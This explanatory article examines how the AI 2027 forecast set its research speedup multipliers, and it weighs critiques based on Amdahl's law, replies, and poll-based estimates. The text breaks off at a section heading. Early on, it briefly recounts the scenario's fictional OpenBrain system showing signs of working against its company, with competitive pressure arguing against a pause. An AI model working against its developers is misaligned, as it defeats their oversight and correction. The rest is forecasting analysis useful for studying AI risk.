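# The research speedup multipliers in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast: how they were set, criticized and revised

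## The forecast and its research speedup multipliers

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence in the form of a story. It runs month by month from the middle of 2025, and by December 2027 a fictional American company has AI that far outperforms people at every cognitive task. Most of the progress happens in the last nine months. Once AI can do all the programming in AI research, research speeds up and produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

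The speed of that loop depends largely on four research speedup multipliers, which two of the authors set out in a technical supplement. They estimate that once AI reaches a level they call the superhuman coder, AI software would improve 5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. At three higher levels, the multiplier rises to 25, 250 and 2,000. If these estimates are roughly right, AI could go from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year, but this would take several times longer if the multipliers are several times too high.

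### The scenario and its two forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster who specialized in the project's quantitative work. Their story follows two invented companies. OpenBrain is the American leader, with rivals three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, trails by about six months in 2026. In February 2027 it steals the weights of an OpenBrain model (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves). By that August it is two months behind, with about half of OpenBrain's computing power. When OpenBrain's newest system shows signs of working against the company, the two-month lead is the main argument against pausing.

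Two forecasts accompany the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the superhuman coder would arrive. After allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, both later than the story's date of March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which contains the multipliers, takes the March 2027 date as given and estimates what would follow. "Takeoff" here means the period from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, and the forecast's median for its length is about one year.

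A late superhuman coder would therefore not refute the multipliers, though it would count somewhat against a fast takeoff. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that early coding automation is a sign that AI needs relatively little extra computing power and algorithmic progress to get from one level to the next, so the levels above are likely to be close together too. The one-year median is conditional on the superhuman coder arriving early.

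Some numbers in the story differ from those in the takeoff forecast. When OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder, its multiplier is 4 in the story and 5 in the forecast. In the story, it then reaches 25 in August 2027 and 50 a month later. Lifland told AXRP that moving dates in the story meant rewriting large parts of it, so the takeoff forecast mostly explains the authors' reasoning, although it did influence the spacing of the milestones. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story for a wide audience, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The authors' views have since moved in both directions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the second of the four milestones to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

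### The four milestones

A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI system that does the coding in AI research at least as well as the company's best coder, quickly and cheaply. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition requires that the company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using no more than 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the best coder. They chose 5% because they expect companies to be spending about that share on automated research by then. For a company with 1,000 researchers, the definition implies 30,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes the best coder a month.

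Coding here covers building, running and monitoring experiments, but not deciding which ones are worth running. The thirtyfold speed refers to how quickly the model finishes tasks, excluding time spent waiting for experiments to run. The model need not "think" 30 times faster than a person. Thirty times as many workers at 30 times the speed would provide at least 900 times the coding labor of the human staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to make research only about five times faster, which suggests they think much besides coding labor limits research.

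A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same speed and number conditions for all of AI research. It mainly adds research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. The authors put a 15% chance on the first SC already being an SAR, partly because people have been bad at predicting which skills will be hardest to automate.

The third milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), is twice as far above the company's best researcher in skill as the best researcher is above the median one. The scale is logarithmic, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio: if the best researcher's labor were worth three times the median researcher's, the SIAR's would be worth nine times the best researcher's. The conditions on speed and number still apply.

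The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) applies the same measure to every cognitive task and compares the AI with whole professions instead of one company's staff. In each field, an ASI's lead over the best human professional must be twice that professional's lead over the median one, so an AI that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at law would not qualify.

These definitions are strict, and other milestones with similar names are easier to reach. The authors' later model starts from an Automated Coder, which only has to be able to replace the company's human coders and needs no thirtyfold advantage in speed or numbers, so a date forecast for it does not apply to the stricter milestone.

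### What a multiplier of five means

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast defines the research speedup multiplier as the number of weeks the leading company would need, without AI help, to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with that help. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of a given amount of computing power, whether through better training methods, better data or an entirely new approach.

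Neither the version of the company with AI nor the version without it may add much hardware. The version without AI can't use models from after 2024 as research assistants, but it may still experiment on AI or use it to generate synthetic training data. Its human staff is the one OpenBrain would have had if past hiring trends had continued. Kokotajlo and Lifland fixed the staff this way because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers it no longer needed, without any change in its AI. They admit that the result is inelegant. The multiplier is also hard to measure, because no real company has a counterpart that works without AI, so anyone who reports one has had to estimate how fast the company would progress without AI.

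The multiplier also covers the entire research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI lets engineers write code ten times faster, the multiplier will be well below ten. Figures for coding alone are common, but they are not comparable to the 5 in the forecast. The names for the quantity don't make this clear. The authors first called it the "AI R&D progress multiplier", and Lifland now calls it "AI software R&D uplift".

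### What the multiplier leaves out

The multiplier applies only to software progress, not to growth in computing power. AI improves both because developers train it with more compute and because better software gets more capability from a given amount of compute. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a better algorithm can go into the next model almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

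This is why a multiplier of 10 does not make AI progress ten times faster. In *AI 2027*, software accounts for about half of normal progress and compute for the other half. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, its supply of compute is still growing at the ordinary pace. If *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from software and *M* is the multiplier, then

overall speedup = *s* × *M* + (1 − *s*).

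If *s* is one half and *M* is 10, the result is 5.5, which the story rounds to about 5. Raising the multiplier *M* to 25 would give 13.

The one-half share for software is a rough figure. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed it for 2024, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, gave about the same share for the period since 2020. The true share depends on how fast software efficiency and training compute are each growing. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Software would account for half of all progress only if training compute were also growing about sixfold a year; if compute grew more slowly, the software share would be higher. With a software share of 70%, a multiplier of 10 would speed up overall progress 7.3 times. Correcting the share is worthwhile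 but cannot by itself turn a slow takeoff into a fast one, because even a share of 100% would only make the overall speedup equal to the multiplier.

Unlike the story, the takeoff forecast assumes that training compute does not grow. This is conservative, since real companies would presumably keep buying chips.

The multiplier also leaves out the exhaustion of easy ideas, which is the omission more likely to mislead. A multiplier compares two research efforts facing the same unsolved problems at the same moment, not this year's pace with last year's. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten more years, the faster effort runs out of the same improvements after 18 to 37 days,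 and progress stops even though the multiplier is still 100.

Lifland told AXRP that in their original timelines model, he and his co-authors mistakenly treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of the rate at which software improves, ignoring the fact that each further improvement is harder to find. The takeoff forecast avoids that mistake by accounting for the growing difficulty separately, in the human-only years. These are the years a fixed human staff would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help and on fixed hardware. A simulation then uses the multipliers to convert those years into calendar time.

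| Milestone | Research speedup multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 19 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

The dates are from the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain does not slow down. The 4 years in the first row apply only if the SC is not already an SAR. The medians add up to 118 years of human research, which takes nine months in the story. The forecast's median date for ASI is April 2028, a little later than the story's date.

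### How much of this is judgment

In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They argued that this was unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from, and they describe the multiplier of 5 as just a guess. Kokotajlo chose some of the parameters and Lifland chose others. They did not have time to estimate each one independently, so their agreement on the overall result is weaker support than it sounds.

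The simulation also draws the human-only years from wide distributions but holds each milestone's multiplier at a single value. For the last step, the 80% range of human-only years runs from 2.4 to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland list the fixed multipliers among the forecast's limitations. Their 80% range for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about the multipliers, such as whether 25 should have been 8 or 80. Including that uncertainty would widen the range, and the chart of results doesn't show by how much.

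Someone judging the forecast should start with units, because figures for coding speed, software progress and overall AI progress can differ severalfold for the same company. The multipliers are best examined next, from lowest to highest. The forecast derives the 5 and the 25 separately, so either can be wrong without the other. It scales up the 25 to get the 250 and the 2,000, so if the 25 is twice too high, both larger numbers are too. The human-only years come after the multipliers, along with two obstacles that could hold back progress however good the AI is: a shortage of compute for experiments and a growing shortage of good ideas. Measurements from real companies follow, though so far they can test only the lowest multipliers. The value of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent should be judged last, because an error in any of the earlier numbers changes it.

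## Checking the fivefold speedup from a superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make the coding in AI research about 100 times faster and research as a whole about 5 times faster. The 5 is the product of a few guessed speedups. Each guess is modest, but multiplying them together is harder to defend. The larger multipliers have also drawn an objection based on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can be sped up by speeding up only some of its steps, but this objection matters more for the 5 than for those larger multipliers.

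### From a hundredfold to a fivefold gain

A superhuman coder runs experiments but leaves most of the choosing and interpreting to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it speeds up coding about 100-fold, because its agents are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as human coders, and each one matches the best coder rather than the average one.

Their description of an ordinary month at an AI company explains why the overall speedup is so far below 100. Most of the company's chips are used for one big training run, and the research teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with tiny test runs in between to catch mistakes. While one team writes code or studies its results, the shared chips run another team's experiments. Because these chips are rarely idle, the company could run hardly any more experiments of the same kind even if coding took no time. Nearly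 all the gain would have to come from learning more per hour of computing. They list four ways abundant coding labor might help with that, and one drawback.

| Factor | How it works | Estimated speedup | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The most valuable project gets all the experiment compute for a while | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams test ideas at a smaller scale, or move to work that needs little compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
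| Less waste | Agents find bugs before a run, stop finished or failed runs early and use the chips more fully | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | One run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one model share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is the natural middle for numbers that will themselves be multiplied. The five midpoints give

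2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8.

The authors' own simulation also produced 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10.

Flexible prioritization is the largest factor and the least obvious. Suppose a team normally has 20% of the experiment compute. If the team got all the compute today, it would go perhaps 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends, so the team could go about 5 times faster. But the other 80% of the compute came from projects that have now stopped. The company as a whole gains only if an hour of computing is worth more on the favored project than on the average one. For a speedup of 1.5 to 3, that hour must be worth 1.5 to 3 times as much. Someone also has to identify that project, and the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't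 imply that it can do this better than the human staff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then considered what the list leaves out. A superhuman coder could build richer training environments, which would improve the models directly, and it would help a little with choosing experiments. But there may be unnoticed bottlenecks, and the time people need to think, analyze and plan might become a limit sooner than expected. They also tried extending the same list to the next milestone, which gave a number they considered too high, and they settled on 5.

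### Whether the factors overlap

The interval of 3.4 to 10 depends on the assumption that errors in the four factors are independent. If each range in the table is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, independent errors give the product a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, which matches the authors' figure. If the errors all went in the same direction, the interval would be 1.9 to 18. The errors are probably correlated to some extent, because all four gains depend on how well extra coding labor can make up for a shortage of computing power, and anyone who thinks it does so poorly would have reason to lower all four.

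Correlated errors widen the interval without moving its middle, but correcting for double counting would lower the middle. Double counting is most likely between smaller experiments and less waste. Multiplying these two factors is correct if the second saving applies to what remains after the first. For example, a company that halves the size of its experiments and then halves the waste in what remains needs a quarter of the compute. If both factors count some of the same saved compute, multiplying them overstates the speedup. If they count exactly the same saving, the total would fall from 5.8 to 3.8.

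Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives some reason to suspect an overlap. It reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who pointed out that large experiments lose little time to bugs because teams have usually found the bugs at a smaller scale. Small experiments do have bugs, but most of what goes into them is people's coding time, which a superhuman coder has already made negligible. So finding bugs may save less compute than estimated in the table. Making experiments smaller also conflicts with making them fancier, since a run that tests more variables will often need to be larger.

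The same interviews offer a rough test of whether separate speedup factors can be multiplied together. Forethought asked the five researchers to imagine that their company had 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is a much stronger assumption than a superhuman coder, but the questions resemble the forecast's list. The researchers separately estimated how much it would help if experiments never had bugs, if they were better designed, if they were smaller where possible, and if the company allocated resources better. They also estimated the overall pace of progress directly. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the separate answers typically multiply to about 14, while the direct answers average about 5.

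The two numbers measure different things, so the almost threefold gap between them is not strong evidence that multiplying factors overstates the total. The direct question was about all AI progress, including the part that comes from growing compute. If software is half of normal progress, an overall speedup of 5 corresponds to a software speedup of 9, so 14 should be compared with 9.

The individual answers also vary too much to support a correction. Three researchers gave a number for every factor. One researcher's answers multiply to 1.9, within the range of their direct estimates of 1.5 to 3. Another's multiply to about 1.5, well below direct estimates of 3 to 10. The third's multiply to somewhere between 400 and 20,000, against a direct estimate of 20. People who work in the field evidently have trouble making their estimates of the parts agree with their estimates of the whole, and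 the product can be lower or higher than the direct estimate.

A more serious reason to doubt the 5 is that the same method produced a figure the takeoff forecast itself rejected. To estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast multiplied the 5 by seven more factors, including a further round of flexible prioritization and a "part II" of smaller experiments. It rejected the result, 417, and adopted 25, which it had reached by two other methods. Yet it lowered the superhuman coder's multiplier by only about a seventh, from 5.8 to 5. Errors compound less over a shorter list, so the coder estimate may be less wrong. Still, it rests only on the list, without the kind of survey data that supports the 25.

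### What Amdahl's law allows

Amdahl's law takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, and engineers use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up part of it. If *p* is the share of the original time that goes on steps that can go faster, and *k* is how many times faster they go, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

A project might take 100 days, 10 of them spent on a step that AI can't help with. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, an overall speedup of about 9.2. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed 10.

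For the superhuman coder, *k* is about 100. Faster coding alone would give an overall speedup of 5 only if coding took up 81% of the time. If coding took up half the time, the overall speedup would be only 2.

Coding probably takes a large share of researchers' time, but not large enough for a fivefold speedup. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described planning and forming hypotheses as a relatively small part of a project, with coding and debugging taking longer. But Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* says that software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. The essay concludes that a fivefold speedup would require AI to automate much more than 80% of AI research, or to improve on the experts' research taste, since progress also depends on chips and data. None of these shares includes the time experiments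 take to run.

Amdahl's law in this strict form assumes that more of one thing can never make up for a lack of another. Economists often use a more forgiving formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and the AI evaluation group METR (2026) has applied it to this problem:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time spent on coding. If a researcher gets 100 times as much code and no more of anything else, output rises by a factor of 100^β. Now coding needs to take up only 35% of the time for the speedup to reach 5. With a share of 50%, the speedup is 10, where strict Amdahl gives 2.

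So people can agree that AI makes coding 100 times faster and that coding is half the work, yet disagree fivefold about the multiplier, because they disagree about how far plentiful code can make up for scarce compute and human judgment. The factors in the forecast's table are proposed ways it could, so the strict law doesn't refute them. But the Cobb-Douglas version gives a generous estimate when one input grows enormously, because it lets output grow without limit. METR's formula also measures what researchers produce and leaves out any shortage of compute. Given these limitations and the likely overlap among the table's factors, a multiplier of 3 or 4 is at least as easy to defend as 5.

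The AI Futures Project, the organization behind the takeoff forecast, later built a model with a weaker coding milestone, the Automated Coder, which should get a still lower research speedup. The organization expects a company with an Automated Coder to have a coding uplift of about 20, or 32 in the full version of the model. At the 35% share that turns a coding uplift of 100 into a research speedup of 5, these uplifts would give research speedups of 2.9 and 3.4.

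### Newman's critique

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, mainly addressed the larger multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He argued that speedups above 1,000 are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of research, a requirement he called "pricing to perfection". Under Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 25 is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at its old speed. For 250 the limit is 0.4%, and for 2,000 it is 0.05%, or less than four and a half hours in a year. Newman added that in practice the law often starts to limit gains when engineers are aiming for only a twofold speedup.

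Newman also suggested which parts of the work might stay slow. Building a new model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, testing for safety and informally trying out how the model behaves. Areas such as law or business planning may each need their own training data and experts to judge the results. If a company has no good way to judge subjective work, it can't quickly improve its models at it, however fast the rest of its research goes. He expected the list to grow as models and their uses become more complicated.

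The economists Jones and Tonetti make a related argument about whole economies. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but the remaining tasks are "weak links" that limit total output. They project that automation will accelerate growth, but that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. This supports Newman's general point more than his specific one, because an economy includes much physical work, while most work at an AI company happens on computers, where a capable enough AI could do nearly all of it.

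Newman had two other objections, both more about dates than about multipliers. He objected that the forecasts draw on benchmarks made up of tidy coding tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work. He also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law itself. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a fair criticism to the extent that forecasting resembles planning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was not one of the scenario's authors, replied that the law can't lower a multiplier, because unexpected delays would slow human researchers too. It could lengthen the estimate of how many years humans alone would need. Another of the forecasters gave the law little weight because his own timelines had been too long. Three years earlier he had expected artificial general intelligence around 2060, and he now expected it around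 2031.

### The reply that better experiments raise output

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simple version of the Amdahl objection. They replied that the time current tasks take does not determine the speed of the whole process, because AI can also change which tasks are worth doing. For example, they imagined an AI that is no help in implementing experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but is far better than people at choosing them.

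Suppose a 100-day project has 50 days of choosing experiments and 50 of implementing them. If the AI does the choosing instantly, the project takes 50 days, and this doubling is the largest speedup Amdahl's law allows from faster choosing. But if the chosen experiments are also three times as informative, the company learns six times as much per day, because the law doesn't limit how much it learns from each experiment.

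The reply's logic is sound, but it does little to support the multiplier of 5. A superhuman coder is superhuman at implementing experiments, while people still mostly choose which ones to run. Only the "fancier experiments" factor, at 1.1 to 1.5, directly covers making each experiment more informative. The reply matters much more at the higher milestones, where the speedup depends mainly on how far research taste can exceed the human range.

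Newman was not persuaded even on this point. He wrote that the reply treats progress as the product of two quantities, when it depends on many activities, and that AI won't be able to compensate for every slow one. He also thought choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire long after coding.

Lifland conceded that this objection was more sophisticated than the one he had been answering, but he disagreed about the order in which AIs would acquire the skills. A coding project that takes a person months has few intermediate steps that a computer can check, and its goals are often vague. To handle such projects, an AI would already need much of the judgment that research requires. If Lifland is right, a superhuman coder would be harder to build, but it would already have decent research taste, which would make a multiplier of 5 or more easier to believe.

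### The reply that the milestones include the slowest task

Greenblatt's main reply in the comments under Newman's post began with pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. He considered a billion digital copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematical research also consists of many different activities, but Greenblatt expected it to go more than 1,000 times faster because the copies could do whatever the originals did. On this view, the variety of tasks doesn't limit the speedup if an AI can do all of them. Any remaining limit would have to come from outside the researchers' own work, most obviously from the compute available for experiments.

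Newman offered a counterexample with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the total work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives almost no help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the speedup can't exceed 100. Greenblatt answered that an AI with such gaps would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher. An AI that met the definition would be at least as good as the best people at all ten activities and 30 times faster, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. He proposed judging whether an AI has reached each milestone by its weakest relevant skill.

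This is a good defense of the 25-fold speedup against Amdahl's law, but not of the fivefold one. The definition of a superhuman coder rules out slow coding tasks, but it doesn't cover choosing experiments, interpreting them or waiting for them to finish. Greenblatt himself accepted that the objection applies at this first milestone, though he doubted that it would change the overall forecast much.

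Newman accepted the broad definitions in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "AI researcher" to cover only the work of people with that job title. With the term covering everything involved in producing better models, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he said he might raise his estimate of how long the milestones would take to reach. Greenblatt had suggested that a superhuman AI researcher would probably need to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. A company would have to build the first such system without one to help.

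Suppose AI can do 95% of a company's coding instantly, but human engineers still have to do the rest. Coding is then at most 20 times faster, and by definition the company does not yet have a superhuman coder. However long it takes to automate the last 5%, that time comes before the superhuman coder milestone, so the takeoff forecast doesn't include it.

For the superhuman AI researcher, the delay falls within the takeoff, in the 4 human-only years before that milestone. At any given pace, doubling those years adds as much calendar time as halving the multiplier. It is legitimate to define a milestone by its weakest skill, but accepting the multiplier of 25 for that reason raises the question of whether 4 years is enough to reach such a demanding milestone. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only years somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower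 takeoff than the forecast's, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

The boundary of the definition also stayed vague. Lifland wrote in the comments that it should cover everything researchers and engineers currently do to make AI better at AI research, but that he would treat data collection separately. He hadn't spent much effort on the boundary because he thinks research taste is the key skill and transfers well between fields. But data collection is one of the most likely bottlenecks on Newman's list. Leaving it out makes the multiplier easier to defend, but a real company would still have to collect the data.

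### What Newman still disputes

Several of Newman's other answers concern the period before a milestone, when AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. He argued that speed and numbers may not help where quality matters most. If AI chooses experiments badly, running many fast copies of it adds little, and people will have to keep choosing them. He granted that companies can sometimes turn quantity into quality, for example by generating many answers and testing them, but only where they have a good test. He also expected practical delays that a definition can't remove, such as the time between a model becoming good enough and the whole organization using it.

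The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecast's original models, moves some way toward his view of this early period. With Lifland's median parameters, it puts the superhuman coder about five years later than before. About two of those years come from expecting less benefit from AI research automation before that point. The expected benefit fell partly because the old model had made an error in filling in the multipliers between the present and the superhuman coder, and partly because it had ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

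One commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could just as well favor AI if human research is slow because people are especially bad at one crucial task that AI will be good at. Newman replied that this works only if one indivisible task takes up most of the time, and asked which task that was. He regards the law as both arithmetic and a summary of long experience with how complex systems break down into parts.

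Greenblatt made another argument in the comments under Newman's follow-up. He described a hypothetical AI company with as much compute as OpenAI but only 300 employees, all of ordinary ability and working 100 times more slowly. He argued that this company would surely make much slower progress, and that anyone who agrees should also expect a large speedup in the opposite case, a company with very many brilliant and very fast AI researchers.

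The symmetry fails under Amdahl's law, though. If labor takes half the time and experiments the other half, making labor 100 times slower makes the whole process about 50 times slower, but making it 100 times faster only doubles the speed. One can therefore consistently expect the slow company to slow down greatly and the fast one to gain little. Greenblatt said he was skeptical of strong asymmetries, and his argument depends on that skepticism. Newman replied that he still suspected that improving models involves activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analyzing data.

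It is not known whether some work will always resist automation, and modelers have made opposite assumptions. The AI Futures Project's equations let coding automation pass 100%, because the project considers it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, assumes that automation approaches 100% without reaching it and that strict Amdahl's law applies throughout. Even so, human labor becomes 100 times as productive at 99% automation. Staff and compute also grow, and in most of Kwa's simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Very large speedups are therefore possible even if some human work always remains, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking. That takes years in Kwa's model, whereas *AI 2027* goes from the superhuman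 coder to superintelligence in nine months.

Newman proposed watching how widely the speedups spread. When he wrote, AI could already make some narrow tasks dramatically faster, so more such examples would be little evidence for the multipliers. Modest gains across a steadily growing range of research tasks would count against his objections. If the large gains stay confined to a few kinds of work, or people still have to supervise AI as closely as before, the multipliers are probably too high.

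## Checking the twenty-five-fold speedup from a superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher chooses and interprets experiments as well as coding them, so people no longer slow down any part of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the resulting research speedup in three ways. A list of factors like the one for the superhuman coder gave 417, a calculation based on polls about computing power gave 26, and a set of interviews gave 24. They set aside the 417 and settled on 25. The 26 and the 24 agree largely because they subtracted a penalty for lost diversity from only one of them, so the agreement does little to confirm either estimate.

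### The factor list that gave 417

The list starts from the coder's multiplier of 5 and adds seven factors.

| Factor | Estimated speedup | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Debugging experiment designs and stopping early | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments, part II | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 |
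| Better research taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | 4 |
| Better research taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | 2.74 |

The midpoints multiply to about 74, which makes the total 368. The authors' simulation gave 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900, perhaps because it used the unrounded 5.8 for the coder.

They wrote that this result "feels too high" and that they considered the other two methods more reliable, but they didn't say which factors were wrong. The 25 they adopted is less than a fifth of the interval's low end, so if 25 is about right, the list is badly biased and not just imprecise. Overlap is a likely cause, since catching bugs and stopping experiments early were already part of "less waste" on the coder's list and appear again here. In Second Thoughts, Newman showed how fast such products grow by multiplying four gains into a 2,500-fold speedup: choosing experiments 10 times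 better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment. He thought any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

Without the two research taste factors, the list would give 34, which is close to 25. But leaving them out can't be the right correction, because research taste is the main thing a superhuman AI researcher adds.

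The 417 also gives a rough idea of how much too high the coder's 5 might be. If every factor on both lists is exaggerated to the same degree, bringing the total down from 417 to 25 requires raising each factor to the power 0.53, which would shrink the coder's 5.8 to about 2.6. This correction is too harsh if most of the exaggeration is in the research taste factors, which the coder's list doesn't have. So 2.6 would be a reasonable low estimate for the coder, but not a replacement for the 5.

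### From polls about compute to a speedup of 26

In the next calculation, a digital copy replaces each researcher and engineer at the company and finishes tasks 30 times faster. The company's chips don't get faster, so the copies have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work they experience. The speedup depends on how much that shortage slows the research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on two informal polls. In one, they asked AI safety researchers in a Slack group how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. Five people gave six answers, because one of them answered separately for theory, which would not slow down, and for experiments, which would go half as fast. The answers ranged from 0.2 to 1 times normal speed, with a median of 0.6. Without the answer for theory, the median is about 0.5.

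A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked only about having ten times more compute. About 37% of respondents expected to go more than twice as fast, while the Slack group's median answer was 1.18 times as fast. The Twitter respondents therefore seemed to depend more on compute, and researchers at the leading companies may depend on it even more, so the authors lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. Lowering it is sensible, but the polls don't determine by how much.

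To get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they assumed that every tenfold cut slows research by the same proportion. A thirtyfold cut is 1.48 tenfold cuts (the base-10 logarithm of 30), so the copies would work at 0.4^1.48 of their full speed. Their footnote gives this as 0.22, but it is 0.26. Multiplying by 30 therefore gives a speedup from faster researchers of about 7.7, rather than the 6.6 that they rounded to 7.

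They then multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the company's best researcher, and by about 0.5 for lost diversity:

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26.

Their 90% interval is 8 to 139. Correcting the error raises the result from 26 to 29, which matters little compared with the uncertainty about the 0.4. The table shows how the result changes as the 0.4 varies and the other factors stay fixed.

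| Research speed with a tenth of the compute | Research speed with a thirtieth | Speedup from researchers 30 times as fast | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 7.7 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 10.8 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 14 | 53 |

The lowest answer in the Slack group gives a multiplier of 10, and the group's median gives 53. Kokotajlo and Lifland list ranges for three of the factors but only a single value, 7, for the fourth.

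The assumption about equal proportions is probably too generous. If it held in both directions, people who slow to 0.6 with a tenth of the compute would speed up to 1.67 with ten times as much, but the Slack group's median was 1.18. Compute seems to matter more the scarcer it gets, so going from a tenth to a thirtieth should slow research more than the formula implies. In the worst case, research would slow in full proportion to that cut, from 0.4 to 0.13. The speedup from faster researchers would then be 4, and the final multiplier 15.

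After making the estimate, the authors remembered that AIs don't sleep, so they might in effect be 60 or 100 times faster than people instead of 30. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10, which would bring the final multiplier to about 37. Kokotajlo preferred to keep the 7, partly because a poll about a tenfold cut is a poor guide to the effect of a hundredfold cut.

### The penalty for lost diversity

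A company gains more from raising all its researchers to the level of the best one than from replacing them with copies of that person, because different people have different blind spots. Superhuman AI researchers would mostly be copies of each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this lack of variety would multiply the pace of research by 0.28 to 0.95, although the low end is 0.25 in their summary table. The midpoint is about one half.

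This is a much larger penalty than the 0.8 to 1 they applied to the superhuman coder. The difference makes some sense, since people still choose most of the experiments at the coder stage and may notice what the AI overlooks. If every agent shares the same mistaken idea about which direction is promising, more agents won't help much.

But a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, already has enough diversity of expertise to match top researchers with complementary skills. The penalty can therefore cover only shared blind spots and habits of thought, and a fourfold loss from those alone looks severe. Without the penalty, the authors' figure of 26 would be 52. The penalty matters about as much as the compute figure, and the authors had no survey data on it.

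### What the interviewers asked

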